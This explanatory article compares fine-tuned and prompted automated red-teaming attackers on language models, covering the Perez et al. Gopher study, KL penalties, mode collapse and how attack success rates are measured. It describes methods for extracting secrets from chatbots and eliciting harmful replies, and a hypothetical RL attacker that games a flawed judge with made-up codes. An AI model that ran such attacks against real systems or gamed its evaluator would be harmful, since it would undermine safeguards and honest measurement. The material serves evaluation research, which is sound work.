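# Comparing fine-tuned and prompted red-teaming attackers fairly

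## What are fine-tuned and prompted attackers, and how do they work?

Automated red teaming uses one language model to search for inputs that make another behave harmfully. A "red team" is a group that attacks a system to find its faults before outsiders do. Human red teams are slow and expensive, whereas a model can write hundreds of thousands of test prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, set out the basic method, and much later work builds on it.

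The attacker is the model that writes the test prompts, and the target is the model or system under test. A prompted attacker is a model made into an attacker entirely by its prompt, with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) left unchanged. A fine-tuned attacker has been trained further, changing its weights so that it writes successful attacks more often. Papers often report that one kind beats the other, usually by comparing their attack success rates (ASRs). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts from the basic form of the ASR, which is the fraction of attacks that a judge marks as successful.

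### The loop

Every attacker in this literature follows the same loop. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The judge can be a classifier trained to recognise offensive text, a language model that answers a question about the reply, or a few lines of code. The loop needs only the target's replies, so it works on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

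Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders. The chatbot's instructions contain this week's discount code, which it must not reveal to customers. A tester gives the attacker the goal of getting the code. The judge is a short program that searches each reply for text in the format of the shop's codes, such as six capital letters and two digits. The attacker first asks for the code outright, the chatbot declines, and the program returns 0. Some messages later, the chatbot reveals the code and the program returns 1. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used tasks much like this one to train OpenAI's red-teaming model. In some of those tasks, the target must never reveal a PIN, and a program checks whether it did.

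Even a judge this simple makes mistakes. The program misses a real leak if the chatbot spells the code out in words. It also records a leak that never happened if a customer makes up a code and the chatbot repeats it while refusing.

The loop gives the tester a growing list of messages, replies and scores, and the kinds of attacker differ mainly in how they use it.

### Prompted attackers

A zero-shot attacker does not use the list. Its prompt contains an instruction but no example attacks, and the tester samples from it many times, relying on random sampling for variety. Perez and colleagues used a one-line prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million distinct questions from it. They reported that finding such a prompt for a new behaviour typically took a few minutes.

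Zero-shot instructions can be far more elaborate than that. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large model draft specific instances of each goal and general ways to disguise a request, then put both into the attacker's instruction. For this reason, they consider their zero-shot baseline strong. "Zero-shot" results from different papers can therefore involve quite different amounts of preparation.

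A few-shot attacker gets example attacks in its prompt as well, often ones that worked before. Language models tend to continue a pattern, so a prompt that lists five successful messages tends to produce a sixth in the same vein. The examples can come from an earlier zero-shot run, which raises the question of how to pick them. Perez and colleagues picked at random, but with a bias towards high scores:

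P(pick example x) ∝ exp(score(x) / T)

Here the score is the judge's probability, between 0 and 1, that the reply was offensive, and T is a temperature that sets how strong the bias is. At their setting of T = 1/10, an example with a score of 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.1. At T = 1 it would be only about twice as likely. They drew five new examples for every prompt they generated, which kept the attacker from always imitating the same five. With the shop's pass/fail program the scores are 0 and 1, so at T = 1/10 any given success is about 22,000 times as likely to appear in the prompt as any given failure.

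This attacker's weights never change, but the judge's scores still influence its prompts. It also uses compute before writing its first prompt, because someone has to send the whole pool of zero-shot prompts to the target and score the replies.

A prompted attacker can also see the target's replies and revise its message in response. Wallace and colleagues tested this with a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed. For the same number of calls to the target, it succeeded more often when it could refine its attacks in sequence than when it made independent attempts. An attacker can therefore use the target's replies without being fine-tuned, so a comparison that gives only the fine-tuned attacker access to the target can't separate the effect of access from the effect of training.

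### Fine-tuned attackers

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use the list of scores to update the attacker's weights. The tester keeps only the attacks that worked and trains the model to make them more probable. Perez and colleagues trained on 90% of the successful zero-shot prompts, held back the rest for validation, and made only one pass through the data to preserve variety. In the shop example, the training set would be the messages that extracted the code. An attacker trained this way learns what past successes have in common, but it gets no feedback on the new messages it writes.

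Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies that feedback. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target replies, the judge scores the replies, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring prompts more probable. Then the updated attacker writes the next batch. The score that drives the updates is the reward, and its design varies a good deal:

- Perez and colleagues started from their supervised attacker and used the negative logarithm of the judge's probability that the reply was inoffensive, which pays extra for replies that the judge is very sure about.
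- Padmakumar and colleagues gave 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one and −0.2 for output too badly formatted to contain an attack.
- Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a separate yes/no question for each goal and used a language model's probability of answering "yes" as the reward, or as half of it where a general moderation model supplied the other half.

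All this requires querying the target model. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, training an RL attacker often takes tens of thousands of queries. At the upper end, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the RL stage of its recent production models. They trained it by self-play, in which the attacker learns to break the target models while those models learn to resist.

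### The KL penalty

An attacker trained only to maximize reward does best by repeating its most successful attack. If one wording gets the discount code 60% of the time and another gets it 50% of the time, using the second at all lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) prove in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a single text has the highest reward, the optimal model writes only that text. Better exploration would not prevent this, because the result holds even if training samples evenly from every possible text. In practice, the narrowing starts before the model reaches that optimum. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that training finds a few prompts that work and reinforces them, and the attacker soon produces little else. This drift towards variants of one successful attack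 is called mode collapse.

The standard remedy adds a penalty to the objective. Training then looks for the attacker π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the attacker's prompt, y is the target's reply, r is the reward, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the attacker from before RL began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the prompts that π writes, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when π keeps writing things that π₀ would hardly ever have written. The number β sets the price of that departure.

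In plain words, the penalty charges the attacker for concentrating. The starting model spreads its probability over many different messages, and to pile everything onto one of them the attacker must move a long way from where it started. Each further step towards repetition has to earn enough extra reward to cover its cost, so the drift slows, and it stops where the gain no longer pays. Korbak and colleagues give the exact stopping point:

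π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Every prompt keeps its original probability, multiplied by a bonus for reward.

This has the same form as the few-shot rule, with β in place of T. If the zero-shot attacker is π₀ and the score is the reward, drawing from a large pool of zero-shot prompts with weights exp(score/T) approximates this same distribution. The few-shot method then uses the draws as examples to imitate, whereas RL trains the attacker's parameters to approximate the distribution.

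The formula also shows that a weak penalty does little to prevent collapse. Suppose the starting model wrote the two wordings from earlier, with success rates of 60% and 50%, equally often. At β = 0.1 the ideal attacker uses the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.01 the ratio is about 22,000, so the attacker has effectively collapsed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that under common settings the optimum of the objective is itself a collapsed attacker, so a better training algorithm would not prevent the collapse. They add that equal rewards do not lead to equal use. If two wordings work equally well but the starting model wrote one of them a hundred times as often, the ideal attacker does too, for any β.

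*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that pass/fail rewards also tend to push training towards narrow solutions, even though every working prompt earns the same. At very small β, the ideal attacker is the starting model restricted to its successes, but a real model usually cannot represent that ideal exactly. When β is small, any gain in success rate also outweighs any loss of resemblance to the starting model. The prediction is theoretical and qualitative, but it fits what red-teamers see.

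A large β also ties the attacker to a reference model that may be bad at red teaming, as Hong and colleagues point out. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) derives a similar tradeoff for planning tasks, where the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy. The choice of β therefore trades success against variety. Perez and colleagues got quite different attackers from three settings of β, so a paper that reports one RL attacker shows the result of only one setting.

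### One named goal, or any failure at all

The shop example is goal-directed because the tester names the goal beforehand and counts only that outcome. Padmakumar and colleagues work this way and report an ASR for each goal. They worry that if goals are left unstated, an attacker trained against a general safety classifier may learn to elicit only profanity, even though the classifier can detect much else. Beutel and colleagues first generate a varied set of goals, then train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives.

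In an open search, any failure counts, so the shop's tester might accept an insult to a customer or an invented refund policy as readily as a leaked code. Perez and colleagues ran an open search for offensive replies of any sort. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) formally define the task as using a fixed number of queries to the target to find as diverse a set of prompts as possible, all of which draw replies that meet some criterion for being unsafe. Variety often matters for practical reasons. *Active Attacks* (2025), for instance, treats red teaming as building a dataset for safety training, and a dataset that repeats one attack is less useful for that training.

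Success means something different in the two settings. If attackers A and B each make twenty attempts at each of ten goals, A might succeed on every attempt at one goal and fail at the rest, while B succeeds twice at every goal. Both would have an ASR of 10% (20 successes in 200 attempts). But if a goal counts as achieved once any attempt at it works (ASR@K, with K attempts per goal), A scores 10% and B scores 100%. In an open search, A's twenty successes may all exploit the same weakness, and neither percentage would show that.

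How much mode collapse matters also depends on the tester's goal. An attacker that repeats one working message is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the discount code can leak, but it is nearly useless for mapping the chatbot's weaknesses.

### Budget, diversity and judge

A comparison between attackers has to hold three things fixed, or at least report them. One is the budget, which includes target calls, computation, judge calls and human effort. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every response that the target generates as one target call, and shows that the number of calls allowed can change which of two methods does better. With five calls per request against the open model Llama 3.1 8B, a method that uses a prompted attacker to refine its messages succeeded on 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for a method that resamples random variations of a request.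 With a hundred calls, the resampling method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Neither method involves fine-tuning. If one of the attackers has been fine-tuned, the tester must also decide whether the calls made during its training count.

Comparisons need to report diversity as well as success rate because fine-tuned and prompted attackers tend to have opposite weaknesses. Beutel and colleagues describe earlier RL attackers as repeating nearly identical successful attacks, and zero-shot and few-shot attackers as producing varied attacks that are much less likely to succeed. Reporting only success rates will therefore make the fine-tuned attacker look better than it is, and reporting only diversity will do the same for the prompted one.

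The same judge should score both attackers, but it may still favor one of them. The shop's program, for example, wrongly counts a made-up code as a leak if the chatbot repeats it. A zero-shot attacker would exploit this flaw only by chance, but an RL attacker rewarded by that program could learn to send only made-up codes. Its measured ASR would then rise sharply even though the chatbot never revealed the real code. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more of this kind of exploitation in early experiments that trained an attacker on a single goal with an automatic detector as the reward. In their main experiments, they used a language-model judge for training and kept the detectors for testing on goals the attacker had not seen.

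## What did the first direct comparison find, and what did it leave uncontrolled?

Perez and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2022, in the DeepMind paper that set out the basic method. They ran zero-shot, few-shot, supervised and RL attackers against one chatbot and scored them all with one judge. The RL attackers drew the most offensive replies and wrote the least varied questions. On DeepMind's website, Perez and colleagues described a tradeoff in which some methods gave more diverse test questions and others more difficult ones. They designed the study to show that language models can find failures in bulk, not to isolate what fine-tuning adds, so anyone who cites it as evidence that RL beats prompting has to ask what else differed between the attackers.

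### The experiment

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which is the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher with a handwritten prompt describing a respectful, polite assistant. The attackers in the main comparison were also versions of Gopher. Each attack was a single question that could open a conversation, and the target replied once.

The judge was a smaller Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to recognise offensive messages. It classified a reply as offensive when the predicted probability was at least 0.5. Its training data came from earlier work at Facebook, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which asked crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and label each reply as safe or unsafe. Perez and colleagues also used 2,598 opening questions from those conversations as a human benchmark and scored the same number of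 questions from each attacker.

Perez and colleagues first built a pool of 500,000 questions written by the zero-shot attacker. The target answered all of them, and the judge marked 18,444 of the replies as offensive. The few-shot attacker drew its examples from this pool. The supervised attacker trained on about 16,600 of the questions that drew offensive replies, or roughly 260 weight updates at the reported batch size. RL training then continued from the supervised attacker with a KL penalty. The objective weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, and Perez and colleagues tried α at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

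The appendix gives these results:

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot (T = 0.1) | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

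The first column of figures is the ASR per question. Self-BLEU measures how much wording each question shares with others from the same source, so a lower score means more diversity. It has weaknesses, but the other diversity metrics in the appendix rank the six Gopher attackers in the same order. For instance, 70.5% of three-word sequences were unique for the zero-shot attacker, compared with 23.3% for RL at α = 0.3.

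For the Gopher attackers, every gain in success came with a higher Self-BLEU, but the increases were very uneven. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.35 added 13.8 points of success and 27.5 points of Self-BLEU. Each change was larger than the corresponding difference between the zero-shot attacker and RL at α = 0.4.

The most successful RL attacker (α = 0.3) produced little variety. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, and Perez and colleagues conclude that the attacker had converged on one successful pattern. They don't report how many of its successful questions used the word. But given its 42.3% success rate, questions with the word would account for nearly half of the successes even if every question without it had succeeded. The success rate therefore shows how reliably this attacker could exploit what it had found, but gives little idea of how many separate weaknesses there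 were.

To study how the chatbot failed, Perez and colleagues sorted the successful questions from the zero-shot pool into 100 clusters and found that the chatbot tended to go along with questions that had unethical premises. Their searches for leaked training data and for real people's contact details also used zero-shot questions. The fine-tuned attackers appear only in the experiment on offensive replies, so the comparison covers one kind of harm in one chatbot.

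### The near-tie between few-shot and supervised

The few-shot and supervised attackers are the best-controlled pair in the study. They started from the same model and instruction, faced the same target and judge, and learned from the same pool of questions. Both learned mostly from the successful questions in that pool. If typical successes scored 0.9 and typical failures 0.1, the few-shot sampling rule would pick successes over 99% of the time, although they made up less than 4% of the pool. The main difference was whether the questions were put in the prompt or used for fine-tuning.

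The supervised attacker, whose weights were updated, drew offensive replies to 8.7% of its 2,598 questions (about 226), and the few-shot attacker to 7.7% of the same number (about 200). Allowing for chance in which questions the attackers wrote, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.5 to +2.5 percentage points, so the data can't show which was more successful. The supervised attacker's questions were more alike, with a Self-BLEU of 49.8 against 44.3 for the few-shot attacker's.

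That is the closest the study comes to isolating the effect of weight updates, but it tests only a mild form of them. The supervised attacker trained for one pass through its data. Perez and colleagues chose its learning rate by validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts held-out successful questions rather than how often its own questions succeed. The few-shot attacker ran at a single temperature. Stronger settings for either attacker might have produced a difference between them.

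Both attackers also depended on the target's replies to the entire pool, and the table doesn't count those half-million calls toward either attacker. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, object that so many calls are prohibitive for a tester with limited access to the target. Their method uses the replies received so far to choose what to send next, and they tested it with limits such as 20,000 calls. For the zero-shot attacker, the half-million calls were the attacks themselves, and 18,444 of them succeeded. For the other two attackers, the calls were preparation, which is worthwhile only if the tester goes on to run enough attacks.

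### What else changed with reinforcement learning

The gap between RL and the other attackers is too large to be sampling error. Even at α = 0.4, RL beat the few-shot attacker by 6.2 points, about seven times the standard error of the difference. But RL changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the gap.

The RL attacker used more target calls, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to work out how many more. It gives the batch size (16), the learning rate and the hardware (128 TPU v3 machines), but not the number of training steps or episodes. At one batch per update, 1,000 updates would take 16,000 target calls and 100,000 would take 1.6 million. These calls are in addition to the 500,000 used for the pool, because RL started from the supervised attacker.

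Some of the RL attacker's advantage could also come from getting feedback on its own new questions, since the few-shot attacker kept drawing on a fixed pool.

RL also got more tuning. Perez and colleagues tried three penalty weights for RL but only one sampling temperature for the 280-billion-parameter few-shot attacker. Comparing the best of three RL results with a single few-shot result favours RL.

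The paper reports no repeated training runs, and the table has no error bars. This matters most for the jump between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35. One run per setting isn't enough to tell whether the weaker penalty caused the jump or that run happened to find an effective type of question early.

The comparison also did not control for the judge, which both supplied the reward for RL and produced the final scores. A reply that the judge rated 50% likely to be offensive earned a reward of about 0.7 and one rated 99% likely earned 4.6, though each counts as one success in the table. The few-shot and supervised attackers used the same judge only to select questions from a pool written without its influence.

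The judge agreed with the human labels on 84.5% of messages in the crowdworker data. Some of the RL attacker's successes may be replies that the judge wrongly marked as offensive, and training the attacker against the same judge that scored it could have increased their number. The published rates all come from this judge, so they can't be used to measure the size of that effect.

Comparing the RL attacker with the supervised one instead has the same problems and adds a technical one. To save memory, Perez and colleagues froze the first 64 of Gopher's 80 layers during RL, but froze only the embedding layers during supervised training. The two attackers therefore differ in which weights could change as well as in their training signal.

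### Offensive questions and offensive replies

In the crowdworker conversations, Xu and colleagues found that bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones. An attacker can therefore raise its success rate just by asking offensive questions more often, and the last column of the table shows that the more successful Gopher attackers generally did so.

The judge also produced the figures in that column, which needed a correction. In the training conversations the human always spoke first and was far more often offensive, so the judge had learned to associate speaking first with being offensive. It flagged 3.5 times as many attacker questions as chatbot replies. Perez and colleagues put a "Hello" before each question to change its position in the conversation, and the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

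The appendix splits the replies by type of question for four of the sources. Together with the main table, the split gives these success rates:

| Source of questions | Success with offensive questions | Success with inoffensive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 26% | 3.2% |
| Few-shot (T = 0.1) | 35% | 5.6% |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 39% | 10.1% |
| Human-written | 24% | 4.8% |

(The appendix attributes the RL figures to α = 0.3, but they add up only with the α = 0.4 row of the main table.)

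RL's lead over the zero-shot attacker comes partly from asking more offensive questions. If the RL attacker at α = 0.4 had asked them as rarely as the zero-shot attacker did, and its success rate for each type of question had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been 10.7% instead of 13.9%. That accounts for about 3 of the 10 percentage points between the two, and the other 7 come from higher success within each type. This is clearer at α = 0.3, where at least 29% of the attacker's inoffensive questions must have worked even if all its offensive ones did.

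RL at α = 0.4 roughly matched the crowdworkers who supplied the human benchmark, at 13.9% against 11.7%, with similar diversity. But the crowdworkers relied much more on offensive questions, and their inoffensive ones succeeded less than half as often. They also had a harder task, because they wrote for other chatbots, mainly versions of Facebook's BlenderBot, some with safety filters, and never saw a reply from Gopher. Their conversations ran to 14 turns, yet the benchmark uses only the opening question, which a patient attacker might well keep harmless. The RL attacker trained on Gopher's own replies and needed to succeed with a single question. The benchmark therefore measures how well questions written for other bots carry over to Gopher, and it understates what the same people could have done against Gopher directly.

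### A small few-shot attacker that nearly matched RL

The appendix also has results for a much smaller attacker, a version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters. Perez and colleagues never fine-tuned it, but they ran its few-shot version at four temperatures:

| 7-billion-parameter attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.3% | 32.5 | 4.8% |
| Few-shot, T = 1 | 5.4% | 33.1 | 6.8% |
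| Few-shot, T = 0.1 | 9.8% | 33.0 | 16.0% |
| Few-shot, T = 0.01 | 11.4% | 32.8 | 24.2% |
| Few-shot, T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 33.7 | 36.1% |

At T = 0.001, an example whose judge score is 0.01 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to appear in the prompt, so the prompt contains almost only the questions whose replies scored highest. The prompted attacker's success rate of 13.4% was statistically indistinguishable from the 13.9% of RL at α = 0.4, and its questions were much more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7 against 51.8.

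Most of that difference in diversity comes from the base model, since the small model's zero-shot questions already had a Self-BLEU of 32.5, so the change from each model's zero-shot results is more informative. Few-shot prompting roughly tripled the small attacker's success rate and raised its Self-BLEU by 1.2 points. RL at α = 0.4 nearly quadrupled the large attacker's success rate and raised its Self-BLEU by 9.5 points.

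Much of the small prompted attacker's success probably came from provoking the chatbot, since 36.1% of its questions were themselves offensive. The paper doesn't split the chatbot's replies by type of question. If the small attacker's offensive questions worked as often as the large few-shot attacker's, they would account for nearly all of its successes. If they worked only as often as the crowdworkers', they would account for about two thirds. A tester who counts any offensive reply could have had about the same success rate from this small prompted model as from RL at α = 0.4, without any fine-tuning. But the RL attacker was probably more useful for a tester who wants to know what polite users might run into.

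The comparison left out an obvious experiment, which was to run the large few-shot attacker at lower temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the small attacker's success rate by more than a third. The same proportional gain would have taken the large attacker from 7.7% to about 10.5%, ahead of the supervised attacker and much closer to RL at α = 0.4. It would still have been far behind the two RL attackers with weaker penalties.

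### Later repeats

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the comparison with small public models and varied the fine-tuned attackers' training data, which the original study had kept fixed. Their attacker was GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, and their main target was BlenderBot. The few-shot attacker drew offensive replies 14.7% of the time. A supervised attacker trained on successful zero-shot questions, as in the original study, drew them 3.7% of the time, and RL from that starting point reached 4.2%. When the training data was successful few-shot questions instead, the supervised attacker reached 42.1% and RL reached 68.9%.

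Few-shot prompting beat RL or lost to it depending on where the training examples came from, and the same reversal appeared with two other target models. Perez and colleagues trained only on zero-shot successes, so their supervised and RL results may understate what fine-tuning could do with better data. The better data also made the questions less varied. In the most successful RL attacker, 83% of the questions contained the same sexual word, much as "invisible" recurred in the original study. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the few-shot questions, which already used such words often. Like Perez and colleagues, they used one classifier for both reward and scoring.

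Other researchers have since dealt with some of the gaps, usually one at a time. Hong and colleagues reran the original methods as baselines and, in one of their tasks, trained each RL attacker with three random seeds. They again found that ordinary RL produced too little variety. They also scored every question written during training, which counts the failures an attacker makes while still learning. *Active Attacks* gives all its RL attackers the same number of reward queries but doesn't settle how many a prompted attacker should get. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports each training run separately. The basic pattern also appears with newer models. Padmakumar and colleagues raised average success on unfamiliar goals from 20.9% to 37.8% with RL, but the zero-shot attacker's successful attacks were still slightly more diverse.

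## Which success rate is being compared, and how certain is it?

Padmakumar and colleagues' figures of 37.8% and 20.9% describe the results of one experiment. Readers who conclude that training makes a better attacker are also generalizing to untested goals and to training runs that nobody carried out. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this step to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years, doctors care about those percentages as estimates for future patients. Doctors would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, however large the trial. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often make this mistake when they compare attack success rates.

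### Estimates and estimands

A measured rate is an estimate. The estimand is the true quantity behind it, such as the probability that an attacker achieves a randomly chosen goal within ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criteria state which replies count as failures of the target, as an ideal expert would decide.
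- The distribution of goals is the population of harmful behaviours that the result should apply to.
- The conditions cover what the attacker has to work with, including its access to the target, its information and its resources.

For the shop's chatbot, the criteria might be that a reply reveals the current discount code in any form. The goals might be all the secrets customers could try to extract, and the conditions might be that the attacker gets ten conversations and can't see the chatbot's instructions.

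An experiment uses a judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of goals in place of the goal distribution. Two measured rates can show which attacker is better if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing, unlike one treatment's two-year survival rate and another's three-year rate. Validity means that each measured rate measures its own estimand well. A bigger experiment narrows the error bars but can't fix a lack of coherence or validity.

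A bad list of goals can undermine validity, as can a judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attack methods. Ten of the requests concerned political activities. For one of these, complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's usage policy; seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. When a target complies with a harmless request, the attack is counted as a success even though the target did nothing wrong.

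With fine-tuned attackers, a coherent comparison also depends on whether the test goals appeared in training. Padmakumar and colleagues used validation data to choose their best checkpoint, a copy of the attacker saved during training. It succeeded 85% of the time on the goals used in training, compared with 33.9% for the zero-shot attacker. On unfamiliar goals, the rates were 29.4% and 20.9%. Its lead fell from 51 percentage points to 8.5, but the scoring also changed, from a language-model judge to automatic detectors. A tester who keeps using the same goals can expect something like the larger lead, but the smaller one is the better guide for a tester who expects new goals.

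### Per-attempt ASR, per-goal ASR and ASR@K

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses per-attempt ASR, the share of all attempts that succeed. Per-goal ASR is the share of goals that count as achieved, so it needs a rule for turning several attempts into one verdict. The most common rule, ASR@K, counts a goal as achieved if at least one of K attempts succeeds. Papers don't name these measures consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" can mean either success by any of several attacks on a goal or the success rate of the single best attack template across all goals.

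ASR@K rises with K even if the attacker never improves. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that with p = 1%, this gives 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts. With 392 attempts, it gives 98%.

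Some goals are harder than others, so ASR@K for a whole list is the average of this formula over the goals, each with its own p. Putting the average p into the formula overstates the result. If p is 10% for half the goals and zero for the rest, the average is 5%, and the formula gives 92% for K = 50, but the true ASR@50 can't exceed 50%. The formula also requires independent attempts, which is reasonable for a zero-shot attacker that keeps sampling from one prompt, but not for an attacker that revises its message after reading the target's reply.

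A tester who makes more than K attempts at each goal can get a steadier estimate. If n attempts at a goal include c successes, the chance that K of them, drawn at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over the goals gives ASR@K for every K up to n from a single experiment.

Predicting success beyond n attempts requires an assumption about the hardest goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals for which all K attempts fail then shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of K. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*, finding that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate. Comparing measured ASR@100 values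 is therefore safer than comparing ASR@10,000 values extrapolated from them.

### Best of 392 against one

The formula explains the clearest failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the target's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of goals against the open model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a gradient-based method. They generated 392 responses per goal with their own method (eight at each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, but they generated one response per goal for the gradient-based method.

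If 1% of responses to a goal are successes, 392 responses have about a 98% chance of including at least one success, while a single response has only a 1% chance. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 89% and 31% which method is more effective. The gradient-based method produces a candidate prompt at each of its 500 steps, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that tests 392 of those candidates, giving both methods the same number of chances.

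They also reran the experiment with 49 responses per goal at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success on many goals, but it also moved more goals from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts. Settings that barely affect the average attempt can therefore have a large effect on ASR@K.

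Repeated sampling can be a strong attack even when the request isn't rewritten. Chu and colleagues gave each of their 17 methods about 50 chances per goal, but their baseline sent the unmodified request only once, and it succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that their judge marked as harmful. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, plus or minus 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%.

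The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so they don't show that resampling nearly matched the best method. Some of the requests were also harmless, and text generated at such a high temperature can be incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 50 other requests and a more usual temperature of 0.8. No request succeeded with one response each, but with 100 responses each, the ASR was 100% as judged by a search for refusal phrases and 50% as judged by a language model. Resampling helped a lot under both judges, so a study that reports ASR@K for an attacker should also report it for the unmodified requests, with the same K.

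### What training adds and what more attempts add

Training may mostly raise success on goals that the attacker could already achieve, while repeated sampling reaches goals that any single attempt would probably miss. Suppose a fine-tuned attacker succeeds on half its attempts at 60 of 100 goals and never achieves the other 40. A prompted attacker succeeds on 5% of its attempts at every goal. Their expected results are:

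| Attempts per goal | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 50 | 60% | 92% |

A paper that reports only the first row would omit the 40 goals that the fine-tuned attacker can't achieve, and one that reports only the last row would omit how many more attempts the prompted attacker needs.

Research on reasoning has tested this idea with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

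Other studies found that training can extend what a model can do. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL on maths and code stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model at every k from 1 to 1,024 on a coding benchmark. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the effect depends on the task and the model's size. On competition maths, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL version as k grew, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. On logic puzzles, RL extended what both models could do. These results may not hold in red teaming, where the target's defences also matter.

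*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports three training runs. Before training, the attackers achieved between 15% and 23% of the 26 development goals within eight attempts, and after training they achieved all of them in every run. But the untrained attackers succeeded on 20 of their 624 attempts, or about 3%. If every goal were equally easy, 100 attempts per goal at that rate would achieve about 96% of them. Training clearly made eight attempts enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether the untrained attackers could have achieved every goal with more attempts.

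### Uncertainty from goals and sampling

Even with a well-chosen estimand, a measured rate would change if the tester drew different goals or sampled new attempts at the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. If each of n goals gets K attempts and its score is the share that succeed, the variance of the average score is

[Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K] / n

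Var(p) measures how much the goals differ in difficulty, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single attempt. Extra attempts per goal shrink only the second term, while extra goals shrink both. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one attempt per goal to four halves the variance, and unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds of it.

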